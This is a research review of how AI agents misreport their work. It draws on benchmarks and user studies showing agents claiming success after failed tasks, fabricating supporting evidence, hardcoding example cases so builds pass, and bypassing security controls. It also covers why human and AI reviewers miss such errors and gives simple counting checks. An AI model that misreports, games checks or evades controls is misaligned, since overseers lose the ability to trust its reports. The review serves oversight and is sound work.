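Businesses keep changing their models, rules and tasks, so their records rarely show why an error happened. In a controlled test, researchers know the right answer beforehand and can change one condition while keeping the rest the same. If the error rate then changes, that condition is a cause, at least in the test. Many tests only measure how often an error occurs, and the researchers' explanations for it are still hypotheses.

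### Claims of success after failed customer service tasks

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what agents said at the end of a task with what had happened in the database. Most of the data came from tau2-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests for a simulated airline, shop or phone company while another model plays the customer. A program then checks the company's final records against the correct ones.

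Agents running on eight models produced 9,876 conversations, of which 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. A failure counted as a false success if that message included a phrase such as "has been processed" and didn't admit failure. A manual check of 200 failures matched this sorting in 91.5% of cases.

| Simulated company | Failed conversations | False success | Admitted failure or handed over | Unclear |
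|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Shop | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Phone company | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

These are shares of failures, and the 616 false successes make up about 6% of all conversations. The sorting is also rough in one respect, because a conversation fails if any part of the final state is wrong. An agent could truthfully report a refund and still count as a false success because it had changed the wrong flight.

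In the airline and shop tasks, only the agent can change the records. In the phone company's tasks, the simulated customer can check the result independently, so an agent that announces a repair too early may hear that the phone still doesn't work. This could explain the 3%, but Advani offers it only as a hypothesis. Only one setting worked this way, and it also differed from the others in other respects and produced only 15 false successes.

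False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In its false successes, Qwen3 tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

Advani found a similar pattern in AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. Some of these agents finish by recording either "success" or "fail", so nobody has to interpret their wording. They recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. The models are old, with GPT-4o among the newest, and the figure leaves out 3,120 runs that ended without a status and two agent designs that always record success.

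In a typical false success in AppWorld, the agent read data repeatedly and then declared the task finished without having changed anything. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made 23 calls to the apps on average, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. Stopping too soon could explain those false claims, but not the ones on the hardest tasks, where agents that falsely claimed success had made more calls than those that admitted failure (51 against 34).

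### Success on two examples and failure on everything else

An agent can also overstate its success because its evidence is too narrow. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs or one that analyses a database. For most tasks, the builder received a written requirement and two example cases. The researchers then ran the finished agent on six cases the builder had never seen.

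They also compared the builders' final reports with the builders' own records. Six of 42 reports on newly created agents claimed a completion that the records contradicted, as did three of 19 reports on agents that the builder had tried to improve, for a total of nine of 61, or about 15%. The researchers found no contradictions in reports that admitted partial failure. Those reports could still contain other errors, because the researchers were looking for false claims of completion, and a report that admits failure makes fewer claims of completion.

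A builder can describe its tests correctly and still deliver something useless, which may be why the 15% seems low given how badly the products worked. The newly created agents averaged 11.2 out of 100 on the unseen cases, and 20 of the 50 scored zero. Eleven of those 50 runs ended development with a score of at least 90 on the example cases, but their products averaged 9.9 on the unseen ones. One builder had written the two examples directly into its code. In such a case, the builder could truthfully report that the product passed both examples, but the customer would learn very little from that.

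Wang and colleagues then varied the number of examples on two tasks, with three builds for each condition. The PDF translators scored 0 with no examples, 34.3 with two and 33.2 with four. Agents that turned documents into presentations scored 4.2 with no examples, 33.5 with two and 15.2 with four.

An instruction to write more test cases and run the whole agent had less effect. It raised the PDF score from 39.2 to 48.9, which is within the usual variation between builds, and left the presentation score almost unchanged. Builders also did not always act on feedback. In eight of ten runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro extended an existing agent, the final version still violated a requirement that the feedback had flagged.

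The products misreported their work as well. Builders delivered an extended agent in 33 runs, and in 13 of those the agent reported outcomes that its own logs or stored state contradicted. One documentation tool left four of its five required output categories empty in every unseen case and declared the run complete. A product with this fault can produce a new false report each time it runs, so it can mislead people more often than a single false message from its builder.

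### Figures that change while an agent edits a document

In Tumpati and colleagues' accounting test, models reported balance sheets that differed from their own entries. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) examines longer tasks, in which a model edits the same document repeatedly. Its test covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, program code and sheet music.

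Every editing task came with an instruction that reversed it. For example, the model split a charity's ledger into one file per expense category, then merged the files back into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would recover the original, so the researchers didn't need to write out correct answers. Each edit ran in a fresh session, and a full run had ten round trips, or 20 edits.

A program for each kind of document extracts the content and compares it with the original. If 200 grams of butter becomes 800 grams, the score falls, but a change from 200 g to 0.2 kg does not lower it. A score of 100 means the content matches the original.

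| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one loss of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2% |

These were the best of 19 models, and on average they lost a quarter of the content. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept a score of at least 98 in only 11 of the 52 kinds of document, and Python code was the only kind in which most of the models reached that score. Scores have risen fast, though, from 14.7 after 20 edits for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, in a version 16 months newer. Models released since April 2026 may do better still.

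Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the strongest ones mainly altered it. A company that checks agents' work by counting rows is therefore less likely to catch the strongest models' errors, because a wrong amount doesn't change the row count.

Longer documents and the presence of related but unneeded files are both well-supported causes of these errors because the researchers varied them directly. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Leaving out the unneeded files raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8. Both effects were small at first and grew over the run.

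Giving four GPT models tools to read files, write files and run code lowered their final scores by 6 points on average (3 for GPT-5.4). A program can move a row without changing its digits, but even GPT-5.4 relied on code alone for only 45% of its edits and otherwise wrote out at least some of the files itself. The harness was basic, so this result may not hold for products such as Codex or Claude Code.

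The test counts lost steps in a recipe as well as drifting figures, and it doesn't involve work reports. Nobody looks at the document between edits, so the test measures how much damage builds up when each session relies on the file left by the previous one.

### What the compounding arithmetic gets wrong

A common calculation suggests that agents will do badly on long tasks. If an agent preserves 99% of a document at each step, then after 50 steps it has preserved 0.99^50, or about 61%. The chance of completing 50 steps without an error is the same if each step carries an independent 1% risk. By this reasoning, a model would have to preserve about 99.9% at each edit to keep 98% after 20 edits.

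The measured losses don't follow this curve. GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% in its first round trip. If it had lost the same proportion every time, it would have had 55.6% left after ten round trips, but it had 71.5%. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 50 round trips, GPT-5.4 still had just under 60%, compared with the roughly 5% the formula predicts.

A few large errors caused about 80% of the damage, so losses didn't arrive at the steady rate the formula assumes. In many round trips the document came back almost unchanged, and in a few it lost 10 to 30 points or more at once. The risk of a large error also varied between documents. In the first round trip, 13.9% of GPT-5.4's runs had one. If each of the ten round trips had carried the same independent risk, 78% of runs would have had at least one by the end, but only 55.2% did. This is probably because some documents and edits are much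 harder than others, so the vulnerable documents fail early and the rest tend to avoid large errors. Most documents also had fewer than ten different editing tasks, so later round trips repeated earlier ones.

In other work, errors that depend on each other can make the outcome worse than the formula predicts. If an agent saves a wrong total in a file that later sessions read, one mistake can affect every report that follows. A check can also stop an error from spreading. An agent that recomputes a total from the original invoices at step 30 removes any error introduced into it in the first 29 steps. The formula is useful for showing that small risks add up, but not for forecasting how a particular job will go.

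### Missing lines are harder to find than added ones

The invoice agent could have noticed the six missing invoices by comparing its table with the source, but models have been poor at this kind of comparison. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models by giving them an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, then asking them to list what was missing. The score combines the share of missing items a model found with the share of its answers that were correct.

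The best average was 71.2 out of 100, from Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning. Scores varied widely with the material. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 96.0 on sequences of numbers but only 40.0 on code changes from GitHub, which was still the highest score of any model on those. When the researchers inserted lines that did not belong into documents and asked three of the models to find them, all three scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code.

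Fu and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty noticing deleted lines because attention, the operation by which a model weighs the parts of its input against each other, has nothing to weigh where a line is missing, as it would with an inserted line. To test this, they put a marker wherever a line was missing, and scores rose by 35.7% on average. The result shows that visible gaps are easier to find, but it is weaker evidence for the attention explanation because the markers also reveal where the lines are missing.

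Models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a bad sign for cases like the invoices, where six of 120 are missing. But the models had to work without tools. An agent that can run code can compare two lists of invoice numbers exactly, though it may not try to. The models were also told that something might be missing, and an agent writing a report usually isn't. All 14 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date.

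### How many instructions a model can follow

A model can also omit things because it has too many requirements to meet at once. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified keywords. With all 500, the best model got 68% right and missed about 160. According to a summary in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), the strongest models' performance held steady at first, then fell more sharply once the list passed a certain length.

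The researchers varied the number of instructions, so its effect is well established for this task. But including a keyword is much simpler than applying an accounting policy. *AGENTIF* (2025) used instructions closer to those that real agents receive, averaging 1,723 words and about 12 requirements each. Compliance generally fell as the instructions got longer or included more requirements. An agent that met each of 12 requirements 95% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 12 only 54% of the time.

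Newer models seem to cope with far longer lists of instructions. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports a rerun of the keyword test on 2026 models and claims a roughly tenfold improvement. Arize sells software for monitoring AI systems, and its post is not an academic study, but the size of the claimed gain is reason enough not to quote the 68% as a current limit. Vasileva is less optimistic in the 2026 paper *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, which varies the number of constraints a model has to satisfy together and scores each one with fixed rules.

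A missed keyword in such a test is an omission, but the test doesn't show whether it would be a silent one, because nobody asked the models to list the keywords they left out.

### Items that never reach the model

Sometimes the model can't report an item because the item isn't in its context. Suppose the invoice agent lists the folder, and the harness passes on only the first 100 file names to save space. The agent reconciles those 100 invoices, compares them with its list and finds nothing missing. It then reports that it has reconciled every invoice, which is consistent with everything it has seen, but 20 files in the folder remain untouched. If the harness added a note that it had cut 20 names, the note would mark the omission, as the markers in AbsenceBench do.

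Agents can cause the same problem by filtering results themselves. In Yang and colleagues' formatting case, the agent's filter would have cut off any list of problems before the model read it.

Compaction can remove information that was in the model's context. An agent might note early in a job that it couldn't open six scans. Hours later, the harness compacts the conversation into a summary that keeps "114 invoices reconciled" but drops the six failures. The model then writes its report from the summary. It could check the folder again, but nothing left in its context indicates a need to.

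Individual bug reports confirm that this happens, such as the Codex session in which the summary left out files the agent had already edited. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects and found some in which the text exceeded the model's limit. It also found that weak error handling and sparse logs often hid the origin of a fault. The study classified faults but did not measure how often a shortened context leads to a false report. A direct test would run the same tasks with full and with shortened tool output and compare the reports.

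### Wrong assumptions that stay hidden

An agent can also have the right information and draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, July 2026) traced how this happens in agents that work on the command line. It used Terminal-Bench, a collection of tasks in which a test suite checks the final state of the system. Seven models, each in three harnesses, produced 1,794 usable runs, of which 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for the runs, and two people reviewed each failed run and decided the final labels.

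The researchers looked for the decisive error, the one that led to the failure. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, and half of the failed runs had their decisive error by step 7. The median point after which the agent never recovered was around step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16. The researchers identified these points in hindsight, so the decisive error may not have looked like one at the time.

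In one run, GPT-5 had to enter a project's folder and build a website there. Its command to change folders failed without printing anything. The agent treated the lack of output as success and built the whole site in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when Git reported that the folder was not a repository. Printing the current folder at step 3 would have exposed the mistake.

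The most common cause, at 30.7% of failures, was a false premise, in which the agent acted on an unchecked assumption about the task or the system. One Gemini agent tried to create a shared folder with "sudo", a program that runs commands with administrator rights. The command returned a "not found" error because sudo wasn't installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and put the folder somewhere else. In another 14.9% of failures, the agent ignored or forgot a stated requirement of the task.

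A false premise is the error in these tests most like an invented standard, because in both cases the agent adopts a belief without checking it and then works consistently from it. The Gemini agent could have tested its belief by trying to create the folder without sudo in a separate command. An invoice agent without the company's policy on file would have to ask, and Srivastava and colleagues' test showed that models ask too little. That test doesn't show how often a model invents a rule to fill the remaining gaps and presents it as the company's.

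Errors of this kind are also hard to see without the original request. Zhao and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the opening parts of 600 runs and judge whether each had already passed the point of no recovery. The model caught 18.2% of the runs that had passed it when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when given the task's core requirements. For failures caused by an ignored requirement, the rate rose from 3% to 22%. Only the information given to the model changed, which is good evidence that some errors are visible only to a reader who knows what the task required.

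In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it. Among runs where the agent received an error signal, it responded to at least one in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs before recovery became impossible. This difference doesn't prove that responding caused the success, because some errors are easier to repair.

In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success and backed the claim with made-up evidence. In 84% of those cases, the fabrication began at or after the point where the run could no longer recover, so fabrication was mostly a result of failure. All seven models are from 2025, and newer ones may fabricate less often.

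### Whether training rewards "done"

The timing of the fabrications does not explain why an agent would claim success when it could admit failure. One proposed explanation is that training rewards completed tasks more than accurate reports. Tang and colleagues suggested a version of this to explain their session logs but could not test it.

A simple calculation shows how such a pressure could arise. Suppose that during training an agent earns 1 point for a job the grader accepts and 0 for admitting failure, and that the grader accepts 20% of false claims of success. If the grader deducts nothing for the false claims it catches, an agent that has failed earns 0.2 points on average by claiming success and nothing by admitting failure. If the grader deducts *c* points for each one, the average for claiming success becomes 0.2 − 0.8*c*, so admitting failure earns more only if *c* is more than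 0.25. The model doesn't need to work this out, because training strengthens whatever behaviour has earned more points.

The calculation assumes that the agent's wording can influence the grader, as it can when the grader is a person or another model. In many coding tasks, including Terminal-Bench's, the grader is a program that checks only the final state of the system. A failed run then gets no reward whether the agent admits the failure or hides it. Training would teach the agent to complete tasks but not to report on them accurately, which is a weaker claim than that training rewards false reports. The stronger claim is more plausible with model graders, since Advani found that confident wording misleads them.

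Some of the test results fit the hypothesis but don't establish it. The models Laban and colleagues tested did best on program code, where an automatic grader is easy to build, but they may also have seen more code in training than crystallography files or ledgers. The gap in Advani's tests between 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for the Qwen model suggests that something about how developers build a model affects its reporting. That could be the rewards, the training text or the default instructions. However, the two models also failed different numbers and kinds of tasks.

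AgentSWE is a closer parallel, although it examined behaviour during a task and didn't vary how the models were trained. Builders could see their scores on the example cases, and many fitted their products to those cases. On PinchBench, a test of everyday agent tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a separate playbook for each kind of task in the examples and used keywords to choose between them. Its product's score rose by 59.4 points on the examples but fell by 15.1 on unseen tasks, so the product became worse at what the customer wanted.

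To test the hypothesis directly, a laboratory could train two copies of a model on the same tasks and penalize only one of them for unsupported claims. It could then give both copies tasks they cannot finish and compare their reports with the records.

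## What users notice, and why a quick review misses errors

An error in a work report does most of its harm when the reader believes it, so it matters which failures people notice. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched Reddit for complaints about agents, then asked 73 experienced users which of these failures they had met and how easy each was to notice. The study covers "delegation failures", in which an agent carries out a task in a way the user did not expect. These include falsely claiming to have solved a coding problem, but not merely being unable to solve it.

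### What people report on Reddit

The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They sorted 120 posts describing failures into categories, then had GPT-5.1 search larger samples for failures that didn't fit any existing category. This added six categories, for a total of 23.

The same model then labelled the whole collection and found 4,367 posts describing 6,623 failures. On 95 posts that two researchers had also labelled, about 95% of the model's labels were right, but it missed about a third of the labels the researchers had assigned, so 4,367 is probably an undercount. The count also doesn't measure how often agents fail, because people post about agents for many other reasons.

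| Most frequent categories | What the agent does | Share of the 6,623 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded or idle execution | Keeps running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Instruction violation | Ignores an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Execution deviation | Departs from the agreed plan or expected procedure | 11.5% |
| Execution misrepresentation | Gives a false account of what it did | 10.3% |
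| Resource inefficiency | Uses far more time or money than the task needs | 9.1% |
| Unsanctioned scope expansion | Does work outside the task | 7.5% |

Execution misrepresentation most closely matches the unfaithful claims that Yang and colleagues found in more than a third of their sampled reports. It can hide a silent omission, as when one user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files without a working update, although it had reported otherwise. Drifting figures and invented standards have no category of their own. An invented standard could fall under scope expansion, or under planning failure (1.8%), which includes plans for work that nobody requested.

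Adherence failures, which include ignored instructions and departures from the plan, fell from 31.43% to 20.65% of failures reported on Reddit over the 18 months. The shares for wasted resources and for agents stopping too late or too early grew. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models became better at following instructions, so users gave them larger tasks with more room for waste. But Tang and colleagues found that violated constraints grew as a share of objections in session logs. They have no category for agents that keep running without progress, so growth in that kind of complaint could lower the adherence share on Reddit without affecting the share in the logs. Neither trend shows whether agents break instructions less often per task.

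### Why memory and post counts don't match experience

In the July and August 2026 survey, participants first described a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each participant then read a definition and a short scenario for five categories and said whether they had experienced that kind of failure. With these prompts, every category was recognised by at least one participant.

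| Failure | Share of failures on Reddit | Participants who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Excessive flattery or apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Sounding more certain than the evidence allows | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Running without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Bypassing a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |
| Passing a check without achieving its purpose | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
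| Exposing private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |

Nobody mentioned flattery unprompted, but 13 of the 16 people who read about it recognised it from experience. Across all 23 categories, how often people mentioned a category unprompted had almost no correlation with how often they recognised it from experience (−0.06, on a scale from −1 to 1). The ranking on Reddit also had almost no correlation with recognised experience (0.03).

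Mittal and colleagues explain the first result by noting that memory depends on cues. A person asked what went wrong may think of one bad afternoon, while a scenario about a fawning apology reminds them of many minor incidents. The small sample also limits the comparison, because 36 usable stories across 23 categories average fewer than two per category.

People's reasons for posting distort the post counts, since few would post about an agent that apologised too much but many might complain about one that used up a day's usage allowance. Two of the eight communities also focus on running models on one's own computer, and complaints about endless loops were most common there. The post counts also measure incidents, whereas the survey counted people who had experienced a failure at least once.

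The survey also misses some failures, because people can only report those they noticed. Participants tended to report more experience with the categories they considered easy to notice (a correlation of 0.46). Five of the 17 participants reported an agent bypassing a security control. This could mean that such bypasses are rare, or that they usually go unseen because they may appear only in a log that nobody opens.

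### Serious failures seem harder to notice

Participants rated each failure from 1 to 5 for how serious it was and how easy it was to notice. Across the 23 categories, more serious failures tended to be harder to notice (correlation −0.61, p = 0.002).

Bypassing security controls had the highest published severity rating, at 4.24, followed by exposing private information at 4.14. Misstating which tools the agent has (1.83), asking for unnecessary confirmation (1.93) and stopping too early (2.35) were at the low end. Unnecessary confirmation requests are easy to notice because each one interrupts the user. Participants considered some failures both serious and hard to notice, including execution misrepresentation and taking consequential actions without asking.

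The low rating for stopping too early may not apply to silent omissions, because the category also includes agents that openly hand back unfinished work. An example of a silent omission is the survey scenario in which an agent said it had finished turning a website into a mobile app, although several core features were missing.

These ratings describe what people expect to notice, and the study did not test whether they would. Part of the correlation may come from who did the rating. People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious and 0.48 points more noticeable than people who could only imagine it. A category that few people had experienced therefore tends to look both more serious and harder to notice. The share of people who had experienced a given category ranged from 7% to 88%, so this effect could shift a category's severity rating by about half a point. That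 is much less than the gap between 1.83 and 4.24, but it could strengthen the correlation.

Users' reports probably make agent failures look easier to notice than they are, since everyone who reported an experience had noticed at least one. Experience with these failures may also lead people to treat the extra work as normal. One participant threw away an agent's changes, redid the work by hand and called the failure slightly serious.

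Mittal and colleagues also found 214 established research contributions, such as surveys, benchmarks and workshops, only 20 of which concerned agents acting for a user whose expectations mattered. Research was generally less developed on the failures that more participants had experienced.

### How developers review an agent's work

Most of the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did not follow the agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who looked at it only skimmed it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 paper, argues that people need to supervise agents during a task because checking the output afterwards can't reliably catch their errors. The interviewed developers mostly checked afterwards, using several shortcuts.

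Some users judged the work by the agent's plan. One said, "I just look at the plan," and objected only if something in it looked wrong. This works if the agent follows the plan, but departures from the plan or expected procedure were the third most common complaint on Reddit. Comparing the plan with the final report isn't reliable either, because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports tend to reflect the plan more than the actual work when the two differ.

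Developers also accepted passing tests as proof that code was correct. One said nobody would need to read the code if the tests were guaranteed to capture every requirement. That guarantee is hard to get, especially if the agent wrote the tests. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, generated tests can run and pass but be worse at detecting faults than tests written by people.

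Other developers skimmed the output, the agent's explanation or its summary of changes. One checked that the changes matched the agent's stated reasoning. This check can reveal contradictions, but the three sentences in the invoice report didn't contradict each other.

Some developers trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well. One released a feature written in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and trusted the result more if the two agreed. Such agreement can be weak evidence because models often make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which a panel of nine model judges provided only about as much evidence as two independent votes.

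Some developers checked the agent's code carefully. One approved every line of software that other people's systems depended on, and others relaxed their checks only for prototypes. Careful reading was slow, partly because they had not written the code. One developer spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Each correction by the agent could also alter other parts of the code, so developers felt they had to review everything again.

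Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks. Agents now take on longer tasks than they did in 2025, so reading everything is less practical and people depend more on the agent's report.

### Why the errors look acceptable

An omission is easy to miss because there is no statement for the reader to object to. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), researchers chose a set of papers and had a language model write a review of them. The review seemed competent at first, but it had left out eleven of the assigned papers. Without the list of papers, a reader could agree with every sentence and not notice the omission.

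AI reviewers miss errors too. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The 93 may have included other omissions, so the result doesn't mean that omissions always go undetected.

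An invented standard is hard to spot because it usually resembles a real one. Someone who has never read the company's policy has no reason to question a 5% tolerance. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on short programs that broke a convention in a field such as insurance. One program calculated the premium for part of a year by always dividing by 365, when the convention was to divide by the actual number of days in the year. For 183 days of a leap year, with a yearly premium of £1,000, it gives £501.37 instead of £500, but the code runs without errors and looks sensible.

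Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much the code revealed about the error. For example, the arithmetic alone was enough to reveal a flat tax rate applied where the rate should rise with income. The experiment used only five functions for each type of error and did not test people. Its result is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model detected more failures when it had the task's requirements. Evidence about people is less direct. The developers in *ParanoiaEval* would have accepted many of the unnecessary safeguards, but they were judging extra code, not false statements about company policy.

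A wrong figure can look as plausible as a right one, and often the only way to tell them apart is to look up the source. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked drafts containing figures from companies' financial statements. Some drafts contained one wrong figure, such as a number from an earlier period, a number from another company or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer caught about a third of the errors when it could look up only one line of the original statement, and all of them when it had nine lookups.

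With only one lookup, the reviewer missed two-thirds of the errors. A random lookup would have caught 15%, so the reviewer got some help from the draft in deciding where to look. The reviewer caught every error on the lines it checked, so the difficulty was choosing the right line. A person may be less consistent, especially after checking dozens of correct figures.

Genuine work can also make a false claim more believable. In the Reddit case with 15 files, someone who opened three at random would have had a one in five chance of picking the faulty one. Otherwise, they would have found three good files and probably trusted the report more. The 225 passing tests could have had a similar effect on someone reading about the misdirected push. These cases show how a reader could be misled, but not how much the accurate parts add to the reader's trust.

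Training may make the problem worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training a model on human approval removes the mistakes people spot and leaves the ones they miss, so the remaining mistakes would be unusually hard for people to find. This is a prediction about AI-generated research, not a measured result. It would apply most to work that people grade by reading, and less to code graded by automated tests.

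### Confidence and measured detection

People's confidence in their own checking is a poor guide to whether they found the errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 participants overseeing agents whose work contained defects that triggered no warning, and recorded how confident they were, how they checked the work and whether they found the defect. How often participants found the defect varied substantially from task to task, but their confidence stayed about the same.

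The participants who missed defects still ran tests and looked at the output, but they did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Some had evidence but misread it. A visible failure could prompt people to look more closely, though the effect didn't always last. The number of checks a reviewer ran would therefore be a poor guide to whether they had found the problem.

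Experts also miss planted errors. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system in which three AI agents assess videos of teaching. The researchers planted errors in its output and asked experts how far they agreed with each assessment. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly doubted 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 51% of false positives, in which the system claims to see something that isn't there, and 40% of false negatives, in which it misses something that is. This difference may mean that omissions are harder to notice, but it may also reflect which errors the researchers planted.

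Even doubt did not always lead to a correction. The experts also gave their own ratings, which they could change after seeing the system's output. They changed 21% of these ratings when the output contained a planted error and 17% when it was correct. A company's reviewer could similarly sense that a report is wrong and still approve it.

People also miss many errors when they check human work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* summarises earlier trials of scientific peer review. In one, 203 reviewers caught about a third of the ten major errors in a paper, and 68% missed that its conclusions didn't follow from its results. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors, and short training courses helped only a little. So a low detection rate for an agent's work doesn't by itself show that agents' errors are harder to find than people's.

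*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* reports that the human caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the worker agents' known errors in three laboratory experiments. These figures understate what the person could have caught, because an agent often corrected an error first, and they exclude errors that nobody found. The human also made mistakes, once saying that the team had not yet collected any data. The lead agent checked the files and corrected this.

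An AI-written review doesn't necessarily help human reviewers find the most important errors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which such reviews drew expert developers' attention to different parts of the code. The developers found a greater number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and they didn't finish any faster.

### What happened when review load doubled

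Reviewers at a company may not have the time to look for errors that reviewers in an experiment usually have. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer in June 2025 set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

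The company roughly reached its goal after ten months. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
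| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

If the 89% also applies to early 2025, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, because the unreviewed share grew from 11% to 32% while the total tripled. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. An approval without comment may follow a careful reading, but reviewers had less time for each change unless they spent more hours reviewing.

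Reviewers don't seem to have given AI-written changes less attention than other changes. After the goal was announced, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same developer in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a decision.

The lighter review had no visible effect on the study's measures of quality. The revert rate, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or many of the skipped human reviews might not have caught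 much anyway.

The flat revert rate is much weaker evidence that hidden errors did not increase when fewer people were looking. Developers revert a change after somebody notices a fault, so unnoticed faults don't affect the rate. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, service incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. A fault can also take much longer than two weeks to surface, as the oversized Azure database did.

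## Checks a person can run in minutes

A reviewer with little time will usually find more problems by opening one other record than by rereading the agent's report. The quickest checks need only a file browser, a spreadsheet and a search box.

### Counting items in and items out

The reviewer counts the items the agent was supposed to handle, then counts the items in the output plus any the report lists as excluded. The two numbers should match. In the invoice example, the folder holds 120 invoices, the table has 114 rows and the report lists no exclusions, so six invoices are missing. File browsers and spreadsheets display these counts, so the check should take about a minute.

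The total has to come from counting the files in the folder. If the manager wrote "120" from memory and the folder holds 123 files, a report on "all 120" repeats the manager's mistake. The report also has to list each excluded file, because "a few unreadable scans" doesn't give an exact number to add to the 114 files processed.

Counts can also match by accident. If the agent skips six invoices and enters six others twice, the table still has the expected 120 rows. Comparing the invoice numbers in the table with those on the original invoices catches this and identifies the missing ones, but takes a few minutes longer. Neither check catches a wrong amount.

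When the task is to read documents, the reviewer can compare the files the agent was asked to read with the files it opened. Smyth and colleagues automated this comparison for 12 models that reviewed sets of files, such as a software team's backlog or a billing service's code. They counted a file as opened if the model received even one line found only in that file. In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened, although all the files would have fitted in its context. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. This check doesn't show whether an agent read all of each file it opened.

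A person can count requirements in the same way. *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of how coding agents follow instructions, found that 77.1% of 8,440 rule failures were shortfalls, in which the agent left out something a rule demanded or did too little of it. Shortfalls were more common mainly because the rules demanded actions more often than they forbade them, and agents broke both kinds of rule at similar rates. A reviewer who reads only what the agent changed will see unwanted additions but not the shortfalls. To find those, the reviewer has to look for each requirement in the work.

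### Control totals in accounting

Offices used these counts long before they had AI agents. IBM's *Document and Accounting Controls* (1961), a manual for punched-card and tape systems, describes a ticket that travels with a batch of documents and records how many there are. The receiving department counts them again. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) describes a similar control sheet with room for a control total, the sum of one important field across the batch. Someone calculates the total before processing and compares it with the total afterwards.

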